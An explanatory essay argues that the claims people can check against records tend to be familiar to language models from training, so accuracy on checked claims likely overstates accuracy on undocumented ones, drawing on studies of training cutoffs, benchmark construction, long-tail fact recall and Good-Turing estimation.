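# Why the claims people can check tend to be familiar to language models

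## Judging a model by the claims we can check

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. People now use language models to answer questions on almost any subject. Most people decide how far to trust the answers much as they would with a new colleague, by checking some of them and assuming the rest are about as accurate.

Suppose an engineer checks 100 of a model's statements about melting points, densities and the causes of well-known bridge failures against handbooks and published standards. About 90 are right. She then asks the model whether a newly mixed alloy would crack after thirty years in seawater, and its answer is no. Nobody can check this without waiting thirty years, so she relies on the model's record and gives the answer about a 90% chance of being right.

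A score of 90 out of 100 leaves some statistical uncertainty (a standard 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%), which more checking would reduce. But if the model did well because the handbooks, or text like them, were in its training data, a thousand more look-ups would barely help her judge its claims about the alloy. A claim is checkable, in the sense used here, if the people judging the model can establish its truth independently of the model with the time and resources they have. Checkable claims are an unusual sample of all the claims a model can make.

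People do extrapolate from checked answers, though more cautiously than this engineer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not change their estimate. The researchers used nearly 19,000 such responses to model people's expectations, and compared these with the actual performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who wanted 99% confidence. The gap in the second case was small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 on a scale from zero to one and the best model, a far smaller one, scoring 0.392. Respondents saw one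 answer rather than a hundred, and the models are old by now. In one failure, Meta's Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly, which raised people's confidence that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong.

### What a model learns, and when the learning stops

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the model, a network of adjustable numbers called weights, processes billions or trillions of examples. For text, it predicts what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve poor predictions. After training on enough pages that mention Dante and Florence together, the model gives "Florence" a high probability as the next word after "Dante was born in". The finished model cannot open those pages, and whatever it retains of them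 is in its weights.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward answers that people prefer and, for mathematics and code, verifiable answers. This stage can add specialist knowledge, and it also affects how the model uses what it has already learned.

Outsiders can rarely find out which documents a language model was trained on. Anthropic (2026), in its Transparency Hub, describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and other sources, such as text that other models generated. Nobody could use this description to check whether a particular claim was in the data.

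A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no text entered the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model debuted on 3 September, so at release it should have had no information about the previous four months. A newer model does not necessarily have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the cutoff for both Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6.

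A model's knowledge cutoff is less exact than a single date suggests. Anthropic publishes two dates for some models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but says the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. *Dated Data* (2024) found that the effective cutoff can differ drastically from the reported one and vary by source, partly because large web crawls contain material that does not match the crawl's date. A model might therefore know this year's news but only an old version of the tax code. Asking the model for its cutoff does not settle the matter. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's date and April 2024 as the model's own answer, while the benchmark's measurements showed breaks in February 2023 and December 2024. Knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated date, which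 is why *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats a model's release date as the only strict limit. Even that limit fails if the developer later adds facts to the instructions included in every conversation.

Many products then add a search tool, which gives the model documents when it answers, so that it can report an event from last week as easily as one from last century. The answer still depends on documents, but they only need to exist by the time of the question, not by the time of training. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that supplying retrieved documents reduces a model's dependence on what it read in training, but that retrieval systems also do somewhat better on subjects with more written about them. For the engineer's alloy, a search might find pages on similar metals, but it will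 not find the result.

### The argument, premise by premise

Two more terms make it possible to state the worry exactly. A documented claim is one that some text states, or supplies the evidence to settle, before developers train the model. A familiar claim is one that the model met in training, directly or through evidence for it, often enough to affect its answer. The argument then runs:

1. Checkable claims are mostly documented.
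2. Documented claims are mostly familiar.
3. Models are more accurate on familiar claims than on unfamiliar ones.
4. So a model's accuracy on the claims people check overstates its accuracy on undocumented claims.

People usually check a claim by looking it up, and they can only look up what somebody has written down. Researchers also depend on what is already written. Vafa and colleagues needed questions with a single correct answer that a program could verify, so they took them from widely used public tests. People can also check some claims by taking a measurement, redoing a calculation or waiting for a forecast to come due, which is why the premise is limited to "mostly".

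The choice of test material is good evidence that well-documented facts tend to be familiar to models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia because it is a trusted reference and developers are likely to favour it in training. The quality that makes Wikipedia good for checking answers is thus also a reason for models to have been trained on it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to each fact, or a question placed in that passage. Kandpal and colleagues counted training documents and found that TriviaQA, a popular set of trivia questions, often asks about facts for which between 100 and 100,000 documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. They also compared five text collections that different groups had assembled in different ways, and found that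 facts common in one were largely common in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). This gives some reason to expect the same of companies' private collections.

Each premise holds only for most claims, so the conclusion is weaker than either premise. If nine in ten checkable claims are documented, and nine in ten of those are familiar, the argument guarantees only that at least 81% of checkable claims are familiar.

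Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents were relevant and over 55% when there were ten thousand. They also deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents, so the relation is probably causal. BLOOM dates from 2022, and newer models store far more facts but still recall some less reliably than others. The leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, and rare facts suffered most. When the models could reason first, they recalled a good part of what they had missed.

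This evidence compares facts that many documents mention with facts that few mention. No document answers the engineer's question, but a model may work out the answer from things it does know. How often this succeeds is the most disputable part of the argument, and it has to be measured separately because a poor memory for rare facts does not prove poor judgement about new ones.

### The same record, two different accuracies

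A little arithmetic shows how much could be at stake. Call a claim novel if nothing in the training data stated or settled it. If every claim is either familiar or novel, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, weighted by their shares:

overall accuracy = s × F + (1 − s) × N

Here s is the share of claims that are familiar, F is accuracy on familiar claims and N is accuracy on novel ones. Suppose F is 95% and N is 50%. When nine claims in ten are familiar, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50, or 90.5%, which is about what the engineer found. When only two in ten are familiar, the same model scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50, or 59%.

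The difference of 31.5 points is the product of two smaller calculations. The first is the share of checked claims that are familiar minus the share of unchecked claims that are (0.9 − 0.2). The second is the model's accuracy on familiar claims minus its accuracy on unfamiliar ones (95 − 50), which is the familiarity gap when the claims are of comparable difficulty. If either result is zero, the model is as accurate on unchecked claims as on checked ones.

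We can't tell from the record how large the gap is. When nine in ten checked claims are familiar, a score of 90.5% could come from a model that gets every familiar claim right and 5% of the novel ones, or from one that gets about 89% of the familiar claims right and all the novel ones. If only two in ten claims were familiar, the first model would score 24% and the second about 98%. Both cases are unlikely extremes, but we can't rule them out from the total score alone, even with more checks in the same proportions.

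The calculation assumes that accuracy within each class is the same for checked and unchecked claims, which is doubtful. The familiar claims that people check may be the most familiar ones, such as a famous bridge collapse described on thousands of pages, while the familiar claims they leave unchecked may each appear on only a few. The novel claims that people can check include sums and short programs. Developers can reward verified answers to these tasks in post-training, so a model may do better on them than on novel claims that nobody can check. Either difference would make the true figure for unchecked claims lower than 59%. The figure could also be higher if the novel claims that get checked are unusually hard. Claims that the model encountered too rarely to retain fit neither class. Counting them as novel is adequate for a rough estimate, but a more precise one would weight several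 levels of documentation separately.

### A leaked test and a well-read model

If the engineer took her 100 statements from a published quiz, and the training data included the quiz and its answers, the model's score of 90 may overstate how well it would do even on new questions about the same metals. Contamination is the presence in training data of test questions, their answers, or text that gives the answers away, and score inflation is the amount by which it raises a model's score.

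Now suppose the quiz never leaked, and the model learned its metallurgy from handbooks. It would score about 90 again on a fresh quiz covering the same material, because it has the knowledge being tested. But that knowledge came from documents and may not extend to the alloy. The score is accurate, and the engineer's mistake is to assume that it also applies to the alloy. Writing new questions removes score inflation but doesn't reduce the familiarity gap.

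It is hard to tell skill from memorised outcomes using scores alone. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, study tests in which a model "predicts" events whose outcomes are already known. They divide the score into skill, memorised outcomes and recency, meaning legitimate knowledge that varies with how close a question lies to the model's training cutoff. The usual audit treats better results on older questions as a sign of memorised outcomes. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so that no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. This result depends on the published cutoffs being accurate, which is not a safe assumption in general, though a further check over a common period supported it here. Zhang and Stadie also prove that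 forecasts and outcomes alone cannot determine how much memorised outcomes inflate a score, however many questions a tester adds.

Real leakage is still a problem. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting, warns that models with recent cutoffs can look artificially strong because many of its questions were already under way while the training data was still accumulating. The people who build a system can also introduce prior exposure. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports results on 293 claims that the researchers had used while developing their fact-checking system, and states that these results do not estimate performance on unseen claims.

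This warning is unnecessary when the unchecked claims are as well documented as the checked ones. If the engineer then asks about melting points she has not looked up, nine in ten of those may also be familiar to the model. If so, its expected accuracy is again 90.5%, and it does not matter to her that the model learned metallurgy from books.

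## What makes a claim checkable, and why that usually leaves a written record

The engineer could check 100 statements because handbooks and standards already contained the answers. The argument's first premise is that most checkable claims are documented, as these were. But people also check claims without looking them up, and some of their methods work on claims that nobody has written down.

If checking a claim creates a new record, that record comes too late to be in the training data of the model being tested, though a later model may be trained on it.

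### Six ways of checking

| Way of checking | Does it need an existing record of the answer? | Does it create a record? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking it up | Yes | Rarely |
| Recalculating | No, though the inputs often come from records | Rarely |
| Running code or a formal proof checker | No, though somebody must write the tests or the formal statement | Usually, but often a private one |
| Observing or measuring | No | Usually, if the result was costly to get |
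| Asking an expert | No, though the expert has often learned from records | Only if somebody writes down the reply |
| Waiting for the outcome | No, because none can exist yet | Usually |

Professional fact-checkers rely heavily on looking claims up. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), an interview study, reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, generally gathers relevant documents and compares the claim with them. *Combating Misinformation in Bangladesh* (2020) found that fact-checkers there mostly used information from open sources.

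A lack of reports can also be evidence. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, analysed 112 Full Fact articles about content that AI may have produced. In 60 of them, the fact-checkers relied partly on the absence of credible reports. Some posts, for instance, showed a satellite supposedly brought down by an Iranian missile. Nobody had reported such an attack, though companies and governments could have detected the debris. This check works only for events that would have left a record if they had happened.

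Checking a claim by recalculation requires no record of the answer and usually leaves no lasting record, but it can depend on recorded inputs. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of tests from Google, includes a question about the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Probably nobody had written down the answer, 5,821, before the test, but anyone with the three biographies can work it out, so the claim is documented. To count as documented, a claim needs evidence about the particular case. Printed rules of multiplication settle the product of any two numbers, but if general rules counted as evidence, every arithmetic result would be documented and the term would be useless.

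A programmer can test code that a model has just written by running it on inputs she chooses and checking the output. A formal proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, can confirm a theorem that nobody had proved before. Both methods leave files behind, and whether a later model learns from those files depends on where people put them.

Observation was the most common method in the 112 articles that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied. In 68 of them, fact-checkers found glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, that anyone can see without consulting a record. This kind of check suits false pictures better than claims about unemployment, so the count is weak evidence about fact-checking in general.

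Measurement also requires no record of the answer, but it tends to take more work. Another question in the FACTS tests asks for the boiling point of triphosgene, a toxic solid that chemists use as a reagent. A chemist with the right equipment could measure it. Everyone else can look up the published figure of 206 °C, and the chemist usually will too. People write down measurements because repeating them takes effort, and anyone checking the same claim later can look up the result.

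An expert may know something that no document contains, such as how a certain kind of weld tends to fail, but more often the expert's knowledge comes from documents. Full Fact used expert testimony or analysis in 19 of the 112 articles. In 32 it used testimony from the subject of the claim or another interested party, such as a retailer whose products a scammer had imitated. Testimony like this becomes a record when Full Fact publishes it.

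When a claim is about the future, a record of the outcome usually exists by the time anybody checks. People check an election forecast by looking up the result. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, keeps running ratings of politicians' campaign promises, as its editor Adair (2013) explained in *Principles of PolitiFact*. Once the outcome is in print, the claim is documented for every model trained afterwards.

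### Why checks and records go together

Five of the six methods can work without a record of the answer, so the methods alone don't show that checkable claims usually have a written record. That premise rests on three causal links between checking and writing. Records make checks possible, people publish their checks, and public interest leads people both to check claims and to write about them.

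Claims are harder to check when records are missing. Many governments choose not to publish reliable statistics, and *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) notes that this makes some statistical claims virtually impossible to verify. Fact-checkers in Bangladesh complained of a persistent lack of data archives. In Bello's *Nigeria's Data Gap Worsens Misinformation*, the journalist Ope Adetayo describes spending two hours looking for data to support the claim that Africa has a data problem. An interviewee in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) said that her team checks what it can verify using records, because otherwise it would have only one person's word against another's.

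Checking a claim also creates a record when the result is published. Many fact-checkers label their articles with ClaimReview, a format that lets search engines recognise them. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) used such labels to extend an earlier collection to 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. They cite an estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year worldwide. PolitiFact alone has a database of more than 18,000, and recommends consulting earlier fact-checks before starting a new one. Worked solutions in textbooks and answer keys for examinations similarly give readers answers that someone has already checked.

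Fact-checkers publish only some of what they check. Full Fact often drops investigations that are inconclusive or find no misinformation, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that this biases its published work towards false claims and clear cases. The American site FactCheck.org does not list claims if the people who made them supplied adequate evidence when asked, according to *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020). A popular falsehood is therefore more likely than a dull truth to enter the written record through fact-checks, though the truth may still be recorded elsewhere, such as in an almanac.

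Fact-checkers favour claims of public interest, which would link checking with writing even if no check needed a document and nobody published the results. Full Fact (2025) is more likely to cover an error by the Prime Minister on national radio than one by a councillor on local radio. Its staff have seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases. Adair's criteria for PolitiFact included whether others would repeat a statement and whether a typical person would wonder if it was true. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking* records that he also named the staff's own curiosity. Editors sometimes leave obscure falsehoods alone for fear of spreading them. A statement that meets these criteria has usually attracted articles and arguments already.

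The same link holds for claims that people can check by calculation. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch. Anyone can confirm that switching wins two times in three by playing a few hundred rounds with cards. Yet the puzzle interests people so much that books and websites have explained it for decades, so a model's training data will contain the answer many times.

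But fact-checkers are not typical users of language models. Someone who asks for a recipe can check it by cooking, and someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it by pasting it into a cell. The evidence from fact-checking supports the premise for public claims about politics, health and the news, but supports it less clearly for private requests like these.

### Checkable is not the same as familiar

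A claim's being checkable depends on the people judging it, and its being familiar depends on what the model read. All four combinations occur.

| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | Copper melts at about 1,085 °C.<br>The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. | Two random nine-digit numbers have a certain product.<br>A sample on the engineer's bench has a certain density, which she has measured but not published. |
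| **Not checkable** | Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon because he feared prosecution.<br>Without the assassination in Sarajevo, there would have been no world war in 1914. | The engineer's new alloy will not crack after thirty years in seawater.<br>A certain patient would have recovered without the drug she took. |

The engineer can look up copper's melting point or measure it in a furnace, and newspapers of the time reported the bridge's collapse. Both facts appear in so many books and web pages that any large model has almost certainly been trained on them.

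There are about 400 quadrillion pairs of nine-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen pair is very unlikely to be in the training data, but a calculator that handles enough digits gives the product at once. The density of the sample is also unfamiliar, because only the engineer has the figure. She can check the model's estimate against her notebook or weigh the sample again.

Many histories say that Caesar marched on Rome to avoid prosecution. A reader can confirm that historians have held this view, but not that it is true, since the surviving evidence about his motives includes an account that Caesar wrote in his own defence. Claims about what would have happened in 1914 without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand can't be checked either, because nobody can rerun events without it. Claims like these are easy to mistake for checked ones because a search finds plenty of pages that match the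 model's answer, though the match may mean only that the model and the reader have used the same books.

The patient's records are private, so her case was not in the model's training data. She took the drug, so nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A clinical trial could estimate the drug's average effect on similar patients, but this would not settle the claim about her. Nobody can check the claim about the alloy yet, but it will become checkable if somebody keeps a piece in seawater until 2056. If they publish the result, the claim may become familiar to models of that time. The density could become familiar much sooner if the engineer published it.

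Most of the claims people could check are not documented. Products of nine-digit numbers alone outnumber all the sentences anyone has written. The premise that most checkable claims are documented is plausible only for the claims people do check, so it matters how people choose them.

### Where test questions come from

People who build tests for language models need an answer key, and the easiest source is existing text. FEVER, a widely used collection for automated fact-checking, contains over 185,000 claims generated from Wikipedia and verified against it. Exam questions are also convenient because they come with marking schemes.

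Some benchmark builders choose documented facts because they want to test memory. One of the FACTS tests has 2,104 questions that models must answer without searching. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers their annotators could support with a Wikipedia page, because it is widely assumed that all developers train on Wikipedia. This is a sensible way to measure recall, but the score does not measure how well a model does on undocumented claims.

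Respecting publishers' wishes can have a similar effect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner version of a set of factual questions from OpenAI. In the original set, at least two people had each supplied a web page as a reference for every question. At one stage, Haas and colleagues removed 809 of the 2,664 remaining questions because publishers of the reference pages had adopted controls on how AI companies use their sites. This removed some of the documented claims that models were least likely to have been trained on. Encyclopedias were prominent among the references for the final 1,000 questions.

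When researchers build a test from published fact-checks, they select from claims that fact-checkers have already selected. For RealFactBench, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected over 10,000 claims from sites such as Snopes, PolitiFact and Science Feedback, and kept more than 4,000. They used language models to help assess whether each claim was checkable, and discarded claims that the models consistently rated badly. Saju and colleagues also used language models to remove claims that lacked enough information to assess, which were about 23% of their claims. Models might be more likely to rate a claim as checkable when its subject is familiar to them. If so, these filters would favour familiar claims.

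Builders also select for difficulty, which tends to make the questions less familiar to models. Cheng and colleagues began with questions that interested many users, chose the least frequent topics among them, and kept only questions that none of five freely downloadable models answered correctly. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, got 76.4% right, and GPT-5 got 55.8%. The questions all concern documented facts, but because they were chosen to be hard, a low score on them is poor evidence about documented facts in general. It is also no better evidence about undocumented facts than a high score would be.

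Researchers can also exclude questions with no relevant documents for technical reasons. Kandpal and colleagues discarded any trivia question for which they counted zero relevant documents, because a zero probably meant their software had misidentified a name.

A few test builders try to avoid facts that models already know. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test for models that search the web, excludes any event whose core facts someone could have worked out from information more than 90 days old. It then keeps only obscure events, in case a recent but famous one has reached the training data. The answers are still on web pages, because searchers must be able to find them. Cheng and colleagues considered relying on facts outside the training data for their search test, but decided against it because models differ in their training data and cutoffs.

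Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two models write 92 news stories around events that were false or partly false, then extracted 1,337 claims, leaving out vague ones. They point out that earlier collections assume each claim has a source to check it against, but a story about a new event, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, may have none. They still judged the claims by searching the web, including news databases and government records. A search can show that Massachusetts has had no eruption, because many news outlets would have reported one, but it is much less useful for checking whether a small town held a free party.

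### What calculation and proof can settle

A fair objection is that this describes only the habits of people who look things up. Anyone with a computer can generate unlimited new sums, programs and logic puzzles, and check a model's answers to them more easily than a fact-checker can check a speech. If people did this regularly, most of the claims they checked would be undocumented, and the first premise would be false.

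In mathematics and programming, the objection largely succeeds. A mathematician can ask a model about a lemma from her own unpublished work, and programmers run newly written code all day. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. A program may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Some new programs are also new only in minor ways, such as a sorting function that differs from thousands of published ones only in its variable names. But a programmer who writes unusual software and tests it thoroughly has checked many undocumented claims, so the premise does not describe her well.

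Outside these fields, calculation usually settles only part of a claim. Suppose the engineer reads in the model's answer that her alloy will lose 0.1 mm of thickness a year in seawater, and therefore 3 mm in thirty years. She can confirm the multiplication, but she can't get the corrosion rate from arithmetic. A nurse can recompute a dose from a patient's weight, but has to look up the recommended amount per kilogram. Claims in history and law involve even less calculation, and the premise is strongest there.

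Laboratory science falls in between, because researchers can check undocumented claims by experiment, though slowly and at some expense. They probably test only the claims that matter to their work and look up the rest. Whether people can check a forecast depends on its time scale. Anyone can check tomorrow's weather forecast by waiting, and no document could have contained the outcome when the model made the forecast. A forecast for 2080 is no more checkable today than the claim about the alloy.

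People who judge a model across several fields may therefore have checked both documented and undocumented claims, with the undocumented ones mainly being those they could calculate, test or wait for. The engineer could add 50 newly invented sums to her 100 look-ups. If 90 of the look-ups and none of the sums were familiar to the model, the familiar share of her checks would fall from 90% to 60%, but she would have learned nothing more about corrosion.

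## How accuracy depends on how often a claim was written about

The argument's third premise is that the model is more accurate on familiar claims than on unfamiliar ones. The share of familiar claims in the engineer's record would not matter if this were false. Most of the evidence for the premise comes from short factual questions, because researchers can estimate how many training documents are relevant to each one.

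### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal and colleagues first posted their study in 2022, and later work followed its pattern. Their text collections came to 2.1 terabytes, too much for anyone to read, so they ran a program that finds the names of people, places and things in each document and links every name to an entry in a reference database. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors. For each trivia question, they then counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence. This number is the question's relevant document count.

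A document can mention both entities and still not answer the question. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count of such documents is therefore noisy, but random noise usually makes a relation harder to detect and is less likely to create a false one.

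A more serious worry is that fame explains the result, since famous people and places often appear together. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's. Overall, accuracy rose with both counts. But among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. To answer a question that links Dante to Florence, a model seems to need training documents that connect them, even if it was trained on many documents about each.

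BLOOM's accuracy more than doubled as the number of relevant documents rose from ten to ten thousand. It also depended on the model's size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the version with 176 billion weights was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million.

Trivia questions mostly concern well-documented facts, so a model's overall score on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on facts with only five relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues expected five times as much data to improve accuracy on such facts only slightly. They also expected little gain from more varied sources, because different collections largely cover the same subjects.

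### Are rare facts simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues had two replies to the objection that questions about obscure subjects may be difficult for everybody, regardless of the number of documents.

The researchers first measured how accurately people answered Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Five annotators had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers marked one annotator's answers against the other four's. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Questions about rare subjects tend to be simple, and the Wikipedia articles on those subjects are short. This shows that rare questions are not harder to answer from a text, though they might still be harder to answer from memory.

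A retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of the questions. They chose 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts and deleted all the relevant documents, which removed about 30% of the training collection. The retrained model, which had 4.8 billion weights, did much worse than the original on questions that had had many relevant documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had had few, because the original already did badly on those. The smaller collection also meant shorter training, which made the retrained model slightly worse in general, so a little of the drop may not come from the missing facts. But both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference between them.

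The nanochat models are small language models trained entirely on an open collection of 97 million educational web documents. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched that collection for the answers to two popular sets of questions, using another model to discard chance matches. They found answers to 66% of the Natural Questions and 71% of the questions in SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia. One nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights gave exactly the right answer to 19.6% of the Natural Questions whose answers were in the collection and to 0.8% of the rest. For SQuAD, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%.

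Models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than fifty supporting documents in the collection as on questions with one to five. The smallest nanochat models, with about 560 million weights, answered almost no questions correctly, however many documents supported the answer. They were probably too small to store even common facts.

Models can answer a question without having seen its exact wording. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared questions that use a subject's standard name with questions that use an alternative one. In every model whose training data was open, accuracy rose with how often the subject appeared and with how often the particular name appeared. For questions using the standard name, the subject's frequency predicted accuracy better than the name's frequency did. The models had therefore learned at least partly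 about the subject itself, not just the name.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A 2022 estimate of how large a model must be to match people on rare facts now looks too pessimistic, or at least looks mistaken about storage being the obstacle. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and estimated that a model would need over a quintillion weights, several million times as many as BLOOM. At the time, it was natural to think that models got rare facts wrong because they had never stored them.

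In a paper published in February 2026, Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but cannot produce when asked. The title compares these to empty shelves and lost keys. The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on Wikipedia facts that a reader could not easily guess from the context, and collected eight answers to every question.

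In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if, given the article up to that point, it is right in more than half of its gradable attempts either to continue the text or to answer a question placed there. To *know* a fact, a model had to pass four questions without the article. Two wordings ask for the later-named item, and two give that item and ask for the earlier one. If the article says that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, one question asks where Oasis first played and another asks which band first played there.

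The researchers used page views to separate the most popular fifth of pages from the least popular fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were typical of the leading models.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Known without thinking, among encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | about 21 |
| Known with thinking, among encoded facts | about 96% | about 83% | 12.5 |

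"Thinking" here means writing intermediate text before answering. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro both encoded and knew about 84% of the popular facts (0.995 × 84.6) and 60% of the rare ones (0.945 × 63.3), a gap of 24 points. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones but recalled them no better, it would have known 63% of them. So the difference in encoding accounts for only about 3 of the 24 points, and the difference in recall accounts for the rest.

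Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-oriented models had encoded but could not produce directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded, so it seems mainly to help a model recall what it has stored. Reasoning can also produce answers that no document contained, but these single-step facts are a poor test of that.

The definitions exaggerate the difference between storage and recall. A model counted as encoding a fact if it passed either of two tasks, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four questions correctly. This affects popular and rare facts alike, so it does not explain why the gap between popular and rare facts is so much wider for recall than for storage.

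A larger limitation is that the tested facts come from Wikipedia. Even its least-read pages describe subjects that somebody thought worth an article, and other websites copy them. Page views also measure how much people read about a subject, which is only a rough guide to how much they have written about it. A model may well not have encoded a density that appears only once, in a scanned report from a steelworks. Small models miss many Wikipedia facts too. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights failed to encode 85% of them, and the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%.

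For the third premise, the new account changes the explanation more than the conclusion. Leading models are still less accurate on facts that interest fewer people, and the gap is wide when they answer immediately. But the gap depends on how they answer as well as on their training data, so an estimate from one mode of use may be wrong for another.

### What a search tool changes

A model that is given the relevant text has little need to have memorised the fact. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by giving older open models about 300 words of Wikipedia containing the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare subjects. The usual pattern also reversed, with the models now doing best on questions with few relevant documents, as the human annotators had.

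In practice, a search engine has to find the text, which is somewhat easier for well-documented subjects. But when Kandpal and colleagues used an ordinary keyword search to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question, the models answered more accurately at every level of documentation and no longer did especially badly on rare subjects.

Gu and colleagues found that nanochat models did better when the answer had appeared often in training, even when they were given a passage containing it. Such passages raised the accuracy of one model with 2.2 billion weights on the Natural Questions from 28% to 53%. The models also did better on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the training data than on the others, even with the original passage supplied. Those questions may have been easier in other ways, and nobody checked by retraining the models without the documents that contained the answers.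 Adding irrelevant passages lowered accuracy, and adding more lowered it further.

These results conflict on whether models still do worse on rare subjects when they are given the text, perhaps because the passages and models differed. None of the models had more than about 20 billion weights. A leading model probably reads a passage more reliably than any of them, so rarity may affect accuracy less today, but how much it still does is uncertain. Search therefore weakens the third premise, but only for claims that somebody has documented and a search engine can find.

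### Estimating what the training data left out

Document counts are of little use for facts that appear nowhere in the training data. Researchers can still estimate how common such facts are, using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

If we remove a random statement from a collection in which each statement gives one person's birthday, the rest of the collection lacks that person's birthday only if the removed statement was its sole mention. The chance that the removed statement would be new to the rest is therefore the share of statements that are sole mentions. A new statement from the same sources is in much the same position as the removed one, so this share estimates the chance that the next statement will give a birthday the collection lacks.

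The algebra is short. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a random statement is about person *i*, and let there be *n* statements. The chance that exactly one is about that person is *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all people and dividing by *n* gives the expected share of sole mentions:

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

The next statement gives a missing birthday if it is about person *i* and none of the first *n* were. The expected chance of this is:

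Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

The expressions differ by one factor of (1 − *pᵢ*) in each term. This factor is almost exactly 1 for nearly everyone. When someone is famous enough to make it noticeably smaller, the whole term is close to zero in a large collection.

If 20% of the birthday statements in a set of sources are the only mention of that birthday, about 20% of further statements from the same sources would give new birthdays. But the share of living people whose birthdays are missing could be far higher, because most people's birthdays never appear in public text.

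### From missing facts to wrong answers

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower limit on errors. Their argument applies to a *base model*, which has been pre-trained but not post-trained. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in real text. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies in this way, just as a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain.

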